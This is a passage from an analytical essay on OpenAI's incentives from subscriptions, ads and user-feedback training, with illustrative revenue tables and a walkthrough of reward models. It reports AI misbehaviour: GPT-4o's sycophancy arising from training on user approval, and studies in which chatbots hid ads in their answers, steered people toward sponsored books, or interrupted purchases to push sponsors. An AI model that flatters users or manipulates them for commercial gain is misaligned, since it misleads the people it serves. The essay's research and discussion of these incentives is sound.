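Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so a higher number of daily users does not by itself earn OpenAI more subscription revenue. More use brings in subscription money only if it leads subscribers to stay or free users to start paying.

For someone who already subscribes, a simple formula captures the trade-off:

value of a subscriber = (price − cost per message × messages per month) ÷ monthly churn

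The part in brackets is what OpenAI keeps each month after paying for computing. Dividing that amount by churn is the same as multiplying it by the average length of a subscription in months. If 8 percent of subscribers leave each month, the average subscription lasts 1 ÷ 0.08, or 12.5 months. The formula assumes that the chance of leaving is the same every month, and it ignores app-store fees and the cost of developing models.

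The figures below are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI. They assume a price of $20 a month and a cost of 1 cent a message.

| Messages per month | Left after computing costs | Monthly churn | Value of the subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $17 | 8% | $213 |
| 900 | $11 | 4% | $275 |
| 900 | $11 | 6% | $183 |

Tripling the number of messages makes this subscriber more valuable to OpenAI only if churn falls below about 5.2 percent. A subscriber who sends only 300 messages a month, with churn of 4 percent, would be worth even more, at $425.

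The result depends heavily on the cost of a message. Friar wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI could deliver useful intelligence at "costs measured in cents per million tokens," a token being a word or part of one. At that rate, a reply of a few hundred words costs less than a tenth of a cent, though messages late in a long conversation cost more because the model must reprocess the earlier text. If the average message cost a tenth of a cent, going from 300 messages to 900 would pay off even if churn fell only from 8 percent to 7.7 percent. OpenAI therefore has a reason to encourage cheap text chats even if they reduce churn only slightly.

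### When heavy use loses money

Sam Altman posted in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, which then cost $200 a month, because people used it "much more than we expected" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*, 2025). He had chosen the price himself and "thought we would make some money" (TelecomTalk, *OpenAI Is Losing Money on ChatGPT Pro Plan, Says CEO*).

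If each message cost OpenAI one cent, a subscriber would have to send 20,000 messages a month to cost the company $200. Pro subscribers were probably making requests that cost far more than a cent each. A plan with generous limits also tends to attract the people who intend to use it most.

Altman's remark is direct evidence that heavier use can cost OpenAI money, but he gave no figures and was describing one plan almost two years ago. Now, once a subscriber starts buying credits for Codex or ChatGPT Work, extra use brings in more revenue.

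The $8 monthly fee for Go covers the cost of fewer messages than the Plus fee does. At a cent a message, 900 messages would cost OpenAI a dollar more than the Go fee, before any income from ads. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI forecasts 80% drop in ChatGPT Plus as cheaper tier takes over* (2026) describes a projection that Go would grow from 3 million subscribers in 2025 to 112 million in 2026, while Plus shrank from 44 million to about 9 million. OpenAI had just over 100 million paying subscribers across all plans in early December, so it was probably behind that projection.

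### How long subscribers stay

OpenAI does not publish its churn, so outsiders estimate it from payment data. When OpenAI paused new Plus sign-ups in late 2023, the app analytics firm Appfigures (2023) compared about two weeks of revenue with the previous month and attributed the difference to cancellations. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* repeats figures from the data firm Earnest Analytics that The Wall Street Journal published in January 2025. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* tracks the emailed receipts of about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025.

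The largest dataset comes from Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and three colleagues, who studied US card payments up to April 2026. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports their finding that the four big providers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, kept between 20 and 45 percent of their subscribers for a year. *研究显示美国AI订阅用户留存率低至25%—45%* (DoNews, 2026), an automatically generated summary, gives OpenAI the highest rate, at 45 percent, but puts the lowest at 25 percent instead of Lisa's 20, so its details may be unreliable.

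| Data | ChatGPT retention | Equivalent monthly churn |
|---|---|---|
| Appfigures, late 2023 | 86% of revenue after a month | 14% |
| Earnest, via PYMNTS, January 2025 | 71% after six months | 5.5% |
| YipitData, first half of 2026, not paying for Claude | 80.4% after six months | 3.6% |
| YipitData, first half of 2026, also paying for Claude | 72.5% after six months | 5.2% |
| Egan's team, via DoNews, to April 2026 | 45% after a year | 6.4% |

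The methods differ too much for these numbers to establish a trend. YipitData's analysts may have missed some cancellations, and they started with existing subscribers, many of whom had presumably passed the early months when customers are most likely to quit. Card data can instead overstate losses because, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, customers may come back later or pay through another channel. The recent rate for US consumers may therefore lie between 3.6 and 6.4 percent a month.

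If OpenAI had 50 million subscribers and lost 6.4 percent of them a month, it would need 3.2 million new ones every month to keep its total steady. In October 2025, Fortune reported Deutsche Bank data showing that spending on ChatGPT subscriptions had been flat for four months in the major European markets. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that subscriber churn was still a challenge for OpenAI. But PNC Bank described AI subscriptions in general as "getting stickier" in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*.

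None of this research links how much a person uses ChatGPT to whether they renew. Friar's argument that habit strengthens OpenAI's economics relies on such a link, which is plausible. But someone who needs ChatGPT for work will use it heavily and keep paying, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that extra use causes renewal. OpenAI could test this by encouraging a random group of subscribers to use ChatGPT more and checking whether they stayed longer than the rest.

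Heavy users also have more reason to try competing chatbots. Egan's team found that switching between providers rose around major model releases. People who pay for two chatbots are probably heavy users. Among the people in YipitData's panel who paid for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude in December 2025, 24.7 percent had kept only Claude six months later, and 5 percent had kept only ChatGPT.

### What makes a free user pay

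Suppose a free user brings in no ad or shopping revenue and sends 100 messages a month, which cost OpenAI a cent each. If a new subscriber is worth $213, as in the first row of the example, OpenAI breaks even when about one in 213 such users subscribes each month. If they send 300 messages each, three times as many have to subscribe.

People might start paying for ChatGPT because it has become a habit, or because they have hit a usage limit in the middle of something. OpenAI sells Plus partly on its higher message limits. A limit on free use gives a company a reason to encourage long chats even if users get little out of them, since every message brings a free user closer to having to pay or wait.

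In August 2026, OpenAI made text chats unlimited on the Free and Go plans, which removed much of the pressure that usage limits had put on users to upgrade. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), limits still apply to file uploads, images and other tools. The company also introduced a "Think" button for harder questions, with a dialog that lets free users turn on deeper reasoning or upgrade to Plus. OpenAI would have been less likely to drop the text limit if it had been producing a large share of new subscribers. The company may now expect better answers and extra tools to sell subscriptions, though ads gave it another reason to let free users keep chatting. It has not published conversion rates for the text limit or for these features.

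Habit alone doesn't seem to turn most people into paying customers. Only about 3 percent of US households were paying for AI in February, according to the Bank of America Institute (Michigan Public, 2026). *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports how much Americans said they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50, but the median was only $11.40. A minority evidently value chatbots very highly, while a typical person would give them up for less than the price of Plus. Since that person can use a chatbot for free, they would presumably pay even less for an upgrade.

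### Do subscriptions align OpenAI with its users?

OpenAI argues that people whom ChatGPT helps will "subscribe for the long haul." Customers leave easily, which supports this argument. If the 45 percent figure is right, more than half of ChatGPT's US subscribers stop paying within a year, compared with about 30 percent for Netflix and Spotify. Egan's team also found that customers were very sensitive to price. DoNews gives an elasticity of −4.6, meaning a 1 percent price rise would cut demand by about 4.6 percent. OpenAI therefore can't neglect its customers for long. Switching rises around new models, which suggests that many customers switch to the service they expect to give better answers.

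The same competition makes it hard to pass the cost of heavy use on to subscribers. Yumei Dou, whose firm InAI Capital analyzes and invests in AI companies, told Lisa that flat subscriptions are "squeezed from both sides" because customers see the services as close substitutes, which caps the price, while usage per customer is surging.

But people sometimes keep paying for subscriptions that do not help them. Gyms profit from members who stay away, and OpenAI could profit from inactive ChatGPT subscribers in the same way. In the illustrative example, at 8 percent churn, a subscriber who never opens the app is worth $250, compared with $213 for one who sends 300 messages a month. Using data from a large payment card network, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found in *Selling Subscriptions* that cancellations were much higher in months when people got a new card and had to actively renew their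 subscriptions. This suggests that some customers had been paying out of inertia.

Subscribers may keep paying because they forget to cancel, which weakens the claim that renewal proves usefulness. But this gives OpenAI no reason to increase engagement, because reminding those subscribers about the app could lead them to cancel.

Companion apps, which sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner, often by subscription, raise the opposite concern. A lonely customer may keep paying because canceling would feel like losing someone, even if the app is crowding out the people in their life, so the freedom to cancel does little to protect them.

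There is little evidence that attachment makes people subscribe for longer. In January 2025 figures from PYMNTS, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, kept 47 percent of its subscribers for six months. That was the lowest share among the five services listed, compared with 71 percent for ChatGPT Plus. Character.AI is only one company, though, and its subscribers may include a small group of very attached customers who stay for years.

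### GPT-4o returns for paying users

OpenAI had such a group among its own customers. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that "4o wasn't just a tool for me" and credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression. The post had 10,000 upvotes.

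Within days Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus users and said OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI soon made it available on every paid plan, while free users had only GPT-5. A free user who felt they had lost a friend could therefore regain access to GPT-4o by subscribing for $20 a month.

Bringing GPT-4o back for paying customers does not prove that OpenAI set out to profit from users' attachment to it. Running an older model alongside a new one costs money, which is an ordinary reason to charge for access, and some people wanted GPT-4o for their work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* quotes Altman as saying that such attachment made him uneasy. But subscribers could stop paying, which gave them leverage that free users lacked. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription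 Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the reversal to people canceling, although OpenAI has not said how many did.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). But only subscribers could select it, and about one user in 18 was a subscriber, so the share of subscribers who chose it may have been closer to 2 percent.

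The remaining users were vocal. A week before GPT-4o's retirement, the host of a live podcast told Altman that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. Altman replied that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" (Fortune, 2026).

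## How advertising revenue depends on use

Since February 2026, OpenAI has earned money from free users by showing them ads. In countries where ChatGPT shows ads, nearly every message from an adult on the Free or Go plan gives OpenAI a chance to show one. Whether extra messages are profitable depends on how often OpenAI has a suitable ad, how often people click on it and how much each answer costs to produce.

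### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it works roughly like this:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what the conversation is about.
2. It searches an index for ads that lie close to those numbers.
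3. A language model trained for the job interprets the chat and nominates candidate ads.
4. Other software checks each candidate for eligibility, relevance and engagement. It also applies OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting and budget, and removes duplicates.
5. An auction, not the language model, decides the placement and the price.
6. A final check drops any ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

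In advertising, "engagement" usually means how likely someone is to interact with an ad, rather than how long they stay in the app. But conversation length can still matter. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, ChatGPT's ad system interprets what a person wants over several turns. If someone mentions a leaking tent in one message and a trip to Norway four messages later, the system has more information about what they want than it would from either message alone.

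OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes the auction as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a standard auction of this kind, the software multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance to get a score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up's score. For example, a meal-kit company that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9 scores 2.7, and an insurer that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.3 scores 1.5. The meal-kit company wins and pays $1.67, because $1.67 times 0.9 is about 1.5. OpenAI has not published its own weights, but under this design an irrelevant advertiser has to bid far more to win.

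Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks. They can also ask OpenAI to aim for conversions, such as purchases, though in the standard version they still pay by the click. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. OpenAI's software looks for likely buyers using reports from advertisers' websites and apps about what people did there. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that bidding for clicks and outcomes now accounts for most campaigns. Their share of revenue could be smaller, since a few large advertisers paying by view could still provide a good part of it.

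### Promises on answers, privacy and choice

In addition to its "long-term value" principle, which contains the denial about time spent, OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that it would always offer some way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan. When the test began, free users could also turn ads off but got fewer daily messages if they did, so OpenAI was in effect giving people extra messages in return for seeing ads.

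The software that picks ads is separate from the model that writes answers, so advertisers cannot rank or alter a response. But OpenAI's managers could still make the chat model more commercial by releasing whichever version brought in more ad revenue. No public evidence shows that OpenAI does this. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users could not detect such a change because they have no access to the training data or methods.

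Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and do not see conversations. The ad system has access to much more data. At launch, it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had interacted with before. Depending on the country and the user's settings, it may still draw on chats and memories from elsewhere in ChatGPT. Users can turn this personalization off and delete the data it relies on.

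Personalization lets OpenAI make commercial use of conversations that show no ads. A long chat about a new puppy may earn nothing that evening but could help the system choose a pet insurance ad a week later.

OpenAI does not show ads to people who say they are under 18 or who its software predicts are under 18. It also keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics. In October it said that its safeguards help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*). If these safeguards work, a lonely person's conversation earns no ad revenue while it lasts, but OpenAI still pays to process every message.

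Sensitive topics are difficult to identify, though, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how ChatGPT could reliably recognize them among billions of personal questions. A chat about low-calorie dinners, for example, might be ordinary meal planning or a sign of an eating disorder. WeightWatchers, which sells weight-loss programs, was among the advertisers whose results OpenAI publicized in October. OpenAI is preparing trials in which two ad-checking firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, will evaluate where ads appear, but these firms mainly protect advertisers from embarrassing placements.

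### What a message earns

When advertisers pay by the click, the average profit from a message is:

profit = chance an ad is shown × click rate × price per click − inference cost

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that an advertiser pays $3 a click and that an answer costs OpenAI 1 cent.

| Message | Chance an ad is shown | Click rate | Ad revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 10% | 1% | 0.3 cents | −0.7 cents |
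| Shopping question | 60% | 3% | 5.4 cents | 4.4 cents |

On these assumptions, OpenAI loses more money the longer a casual conversation runs. Ben, the hypothetical user who sends 60 messages every Sunday, would cost OpenAI 42 cents a week if all his messages were casual. Ad revenue from Ana, who sends 14 short messages over the week, would just cover the cost of serving her if two of those messages were about shopping. OpenAI would then gain more from ads by attracting commercial questions than by prolonging conversations.

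OpenAI's head of ad sales, Dave Dugan, said in June that roughly 20 percent of ChatGPT queries have direct commercial intent, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds AI-Generated Ad Creation to ChatGPT Ads Manager*. If a fifth of messages were like the shopping question in the example and the rest were casual, that fifth would bring in about 82 percent of the ad revenue. *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, gives an advertiser-reported click rate of 0.91 percent. That is close to the rate assumed for casual chat, so 3 percent may be too high even for shopping.

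Three changes would make ordinary conversation more profitable.

| Assumptions | Casual chat | Shopping question |
|---|---|---|
| $3 a click, answer costs 1 cent | −0.7 cents | 4.4 cents |
| $3 a click, answer costs 0.1 cents | 0.2 cents | 5.3 cents |
| As above, with ads on 60% of casual messages | 1.7 cents | 5.3 cents |
| $20 per 1,000 views, answer costs 0.1 cents, ads on 10% of casual messages | 0.1 cents | 1.1 cents |

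Cheaper answers matter most because they turn a loss on casual chat into a profit. Friar's remark on costs suggests that a short text reply may already cost only a tenth of a cent. If so, Ben's Sunday session would earn OpenAI 12 cents a week, and a longer session would earn more. One shopping question would still be worth about 26 casual messages.

OpenAI can also fill more of its empty ad space. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports agreements with two companies whose software lets more advertisers bid for ad space in ChatGPT. If the advertisers' bids put ads on 60 percent of casual messages, a shopping question would be worth only about three times as much as a casual one.

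If advertisers pay per view, OpenAI earns money even when nobody clicks. A person chatting for company is unlikely to leave and buy something, but can still see an ad. Charging per view would make ChatGPT's business model more like a social network's, though a longer chat would earn more only if OpenAI kept finding ads to put in it.

OpenAI has also started to experiment with where ads appear. In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), OpenAI introduced a US test of ads with several pictures that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes the format as bringing ads to the processing time between prompts. Generating an image takes long enough for a person to look at something else, and OpenAI previously earned nothing from the wait. If advertisers paid by view, OpenAI would have slightly less financial reason to generate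 images faster, although slow images would also annoy users.

The formula leaves out the value of habit. Someone who chats with ChatGPT every evening is more likely to think of using it when they need a new mattress. OpenAI can therefore recover the cost of an unprofitable conversation later, as it can when a free conversation leads to a subscription. Ads give OpenAI a reason to want people to return, even when it would gain no ad revenue from prolonging a visit.

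### Ad revenue per user

The annualized run rate of ChatGPT's ad revenue passed $100 million within six weeks of the ads' launch and $1 billion by 31 August. In early December, Friar said it had been $2 billion before the holidays and had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday, so the $3 billion rate may not hold in January.

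| | Annualized revenue | Weekly users | Per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads, 31 August 2026 | $1 billion | More than 1 billion | Under $1 |
| Ads, before the holidays | $2 billion | 1.2 billion | About $1.70 |
| Ads, after Cyber Monday | $3 billion | 1.2 billion | $2.50 |
| One Plus subscription | | | $240 |

Even at the Cyber Monday pace, a Plus subscriber brings in almost a hundred times as much revenue as ads bring in per weekly user. The ad figures are somewhat too low because the user count includes people who never see ads. Excluding all 100 million subscribers, some of whom do see ads, raises ad revenue per user only from $2.50 to about $2.70 a year. If all ad revenue came from $3 clicks, the average weekly user would click on an ad less than once a year.

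These totals also suggest that the example overestimates revenue per message. If a fifth of messages were about shopping, the average message would bring in 1.3 cents, and someone who sent four messages a week would bring in more than $2.50 a year. Many people send far more than that. Actual revenue per message is probably much lower, so the cost of an answer matters even more.

OpenAI currently earns much more by turning a free user into a Plus subscriber than by showing them ads. OpenAI projects about $35 billion of revenue for 2026, so ads remain a small part of the business.

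Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives OpenAI's goals as $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. OpenAI will probably miss the 2026 goal. Even if ads had earned money at the August pace since February, and then at an annual pace of $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December, the year's total would be about $1.3 billion.

To meet the 2030 goal, OpenAI would have to earn more from each user, not just add users. Its leaders expected 2.75 billion weekly users by then, so $100 billion would be about $36 per user per year, more than 14 times the Cyber Monday figure. OpenAI would have to show each person more ads, charge more for them or get more clicks. Showing more ads is easier if people use ChatGPT more.

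PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a report that OpenAI wants employees to focus on increasing short-term revenue rather than adding users. That would be a marked change from the October 2025 goal for daily users. Employees could raise revenue through subscriptions and business sales as well as ads, but putting less emphasis on adding users would make revenue from each existing user more important.

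### Zoë Hitzig's argument and the Facebook comparison

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the company began testing ads and explained why in a New York Times essay. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not argue that ads are wrong in themselves. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later versions might not, because the company was building a business that would give it strong incentives to override its own rules.

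OpenAI's limits on ads could loosen without anyone acting in bad faith. Once ads pay for part of the computing, managers include ad growth in budgets and forecasts. When growth falls short, a slightly larger ad or a slightly narrower definition of a sensitive topic looks like a small concession. The person who wrote the original rule may have left by then, and users don't vote on the changes.

Hitzig compared OpenAI with Facebook, which in its early years promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but later abandoned the votes. She thought the stakes were higher for ChatGPT because people had told it about their health fears, relationships and religious beliefs, believing it had no ulterior motive. She argued that ads drawing on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knew how to detect. Her proposed alternatives included charging businesses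 more to fund free access, and giving an independent body real power over how OpenAI uses conversation data.

Events since February support part of her prediction, that OpenAI's advertising business would expand. OpenAI has added targeting by customer list and ads during image generation, and in September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. In an interview with aiadeconomy, *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, OpenAI's head of monetization, Asad Awan, said he wanted ads to become "very native". But OpenAI has not withdrawn its promises on answers, privacy or choice, and no one has publicly shown that it broke them.

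The Facebook comparison fits privacy and broken promises better than it fits time spent. Most ChatGPT ad campaigns aim for clicks or purchases, so the ads resemble those on Google's search page, where a single question about car insurance can bring in more revenue than an hour of browsing. But Google's founders warned in 1998, before they sold ads, that search engines funded by advertising would be biased toward advertisers and away from consumers.

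### Anthropic's case for an ad-free Claude

Anthropic promised on 4 February 2026, five days before ChatGPT's first ads, to keep its chatbot Claude free of them. It argued that people tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, often about sensitive matters, and that ads would feel out of place in those conversations. Its main example was a person who mentions trouble sleeping. It said an assistant with no advertising incentive would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one that depended on ads would also consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something.

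Anthropic also argued that ads outside the answer would create an incentive to get people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. It acknowledged that some forms of advertising would do less harm than others, but thought that such incentives tend to grow once a company depends on the revenue.

When ads pay by the click, OpenAI has less reason to prolong conversations, since a long one with no prospect of a sale may lose money, but more reason to steer them toward sales. The most profitable change it could make would be to turn casual conversations into shopping ones, which a model could do by making a suggestion as mild as offering to compare mattresses. OpenAI's rules prohibit the model from pursuing revenue goals of its own, so OpenAI would have to break those rules or train the habit in by accident.

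Anthropic has its own interest in promising to keep Claude free of ads. It earns its money from businesses and subscribers, so giving up ads costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, and it used the promise to advertise Claude during the Super Bowl. It did not rule out changing its mind, but said it would explain its reasons if it did.

Sam Altman called those commercials "dishonest" and accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to "rich people", according to AIChief. He said that OpenAI was committed to free access and that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the United States used Claude. His argument about access is a serious one, since most people will not spend $20 a month on a chatbot, but it doesn't address how the need for ad revenue might change the product those people get.

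OpenAI's monetization leaders say that internal decisions put user trust first, followed by value to users, value to advertisers and revenue, according to Communicate, a trade publication. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, told AdExchanger that OpenAI was moving "from the attention economy to the intelligence economy" and wanted people to judge its ads by their usefulness. OpenAI's approach of charging for clicks and aiming for purchases is partly consistent with that, but a purchase shows only that an ad persuaded someone, who may later regret buying the product.

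### Experiments with ads inside answers

Researchers have mostly tested chatbots that promote products within their answers, a kind of advertising that OpenAI says it will not use. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun, Curran and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that worked personalized ads into its responses and tested it on 179 people. Participants had difficulty noticing the ads and preferred responses that contained hidden ones. A company that chose between versions of a chatbot by user ratings might therefore not notice that ads had entered the answers.

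*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can steer people toward sponsored products. About 2,000 people picked an e-book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot, and the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book about 22 percent of the time with search, little more than chance would produce, and about 61 percent of the time with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect.

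Models also tend to follow an operator's commercial instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots tasks in which the operator's interest in promoting a sponsor conflicted with the customer's interest. Most of the models favored the operator in at least some situations. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored alternatives in 94 percent of trials. The researchers wrote the conflict into the models' instructions, so the results don't establish what ChatGPT does without such instructions.

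These experiments do not measure the effect of a labeled ad below an independent answer. They apply more closely to Sponsored Agents, where the conversation itself is the business's message. A person will have clicked an ad to start the conversation and should know who is speaking, but the book experiment gives reason to doubt that a label offers much protection once a persuasive chatbot starts recommending things.

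OpenAI could compare people who see its ordinary ads with a random group who do not, and publish how the two groups differ in trust, messages sent and purchases they later regret. It has said only that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong" as ads reached more countries.

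## How user feedback trains the model

OpenAI has used people's reactions to ChatGPT's answers to train the model. Training changes how ChatGPT words its answers, while subscriptions and ads only give OpenAI reasons to want people to like ChatGPT and come back to it.

### From a click to a different answer

Besides offering the thumbs up and thumbs down, ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to the same question and asks which they prefer.

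These clicks alone are not enough to train the model. During training, the model writes huge numbers of new answers that no user has seen, and each one needs a score. Companies therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would react to them.

For choices between two answers, engineers often use the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

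chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If A and B have the same score, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that the person prefers A. The chance rises to 73 percent if A scores one point higher than B, and to 88 percent if A scores two points higher.

Engineers train the reward model on pairs of answers that people have judged. For each pair, the software raises the score of the answer the person chose and lowers the score of the other. The adjustment is large if the model had scored the rejected answer higher and small if it had already scored the chosen answer higher. After enough pairs, the model can score answers that nobody has judged. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method at Meta to train chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

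A thumbs up applies to only one answer, so a reward model trained on this feedback predicts how likely a user is to give an answer a thumbs up. Most answers get no reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that people can leave on messages from Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which one in ten had a heart, to give the reward model enough to learn from. The small minority of users who click can therefore influence the answers everyone else gets.

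The last step is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model toward answers that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals at this stage, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them.

### How the weights decide the winner

OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to put their savings into opening a restaurant. A candid answer points out that the plan leaves no money for slow months. A flattering one praises the person's courage and mentions the risk in half a sentence. In this illustration, which uses invented scores, the main signal covers accuracy and helpfulness, and the total is:

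total = main signal + weight × user approval

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 2.10 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 makes training favor the flattering answer instead of the candid one, even though the answers and the users' tastes stay the same. The switch happens at a weight of about 1.33.

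This can happen even if users only slightly prefer flattery. If the approval scores came from a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.15 would mean that people chose the flattering answer only about 54 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can turn that slight preference into a consistent tendency in the model because it repeats the comparison over a very large number of prompts.

Weakening the main signal has the same effect as strengthening approval. If OpenAI halved the main signal and left approval at a weight of 1, the flattering answer would score higher, at 1.05 to 1.00. OpenAI believes something like this contributed to the April 2025 failure, when it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It thinks that signal and other changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

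### LUPO

OpenAI was training on users' choices before it added that signal. According to the Wall Street Journal article that Low reposted, people involved in training GPT-4o said the model had learned from comparisons ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. OpenAI internally called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization."

One person who worked on the model said OpenAI first trained a language model "to copy the users" and share their preferences, then put it into the training algorithm to "max out the score." OpenAI also ran its own side-by-side tests, which produced an internal measure called the win rate.

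Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better than expected on LM Arena. People there were evidently rewarding something those tests did not measure. That could have been flattery, but also clearer writing or better help with everyday tasks.

Some employees warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular with users. The Journal's sources also credited the signals with the "wow" increase in daily active users. The article does not give the size of that increase or explain how OpenAI separated the effect of the signals from that of GPT-4o's other attractions, such as its ability to handle speech and images.

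These details come from unnamed sources, but OpenAI's reply to the Journal is consistent with them. The company said it had adjusted its training to stop user signals from becoming too powerful, but did not say it had stopped using them.

### How strongly people reward agreement

User feedback makes a model sycophantic only if people tend to reward agreement, and researchers have disagreed about how strong that tendency is. An influential early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), examined 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. Paid workers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated how well each feature predicted the workers' choices.

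Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer a worker would prefer. But no single feature changed the chance that a worker would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also favored truthful answers. When the researchers selected answers using the preference model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

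In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta returned to the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a stricter definition of sycophancy that excludes agreeing with someone who is right. They had an AI grader assess whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader had matched the majority view of human judges on 92 percent of test items.

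| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers agreed with the user equally. People often preferred agreement most strongly where the user was right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter.

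Their detailed results are less reassuring for OpenAI. Votes on Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) resemble the choices that ChatGPT users make between two answers. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases. The gap in Chatbot Arena was also about twice as large when the stakes were high as when they were low. A company that trains on casual votes may therefore reward agreement most where it does the most damage, but it can avoid much of this by recruiting and instructing its judges carefully.

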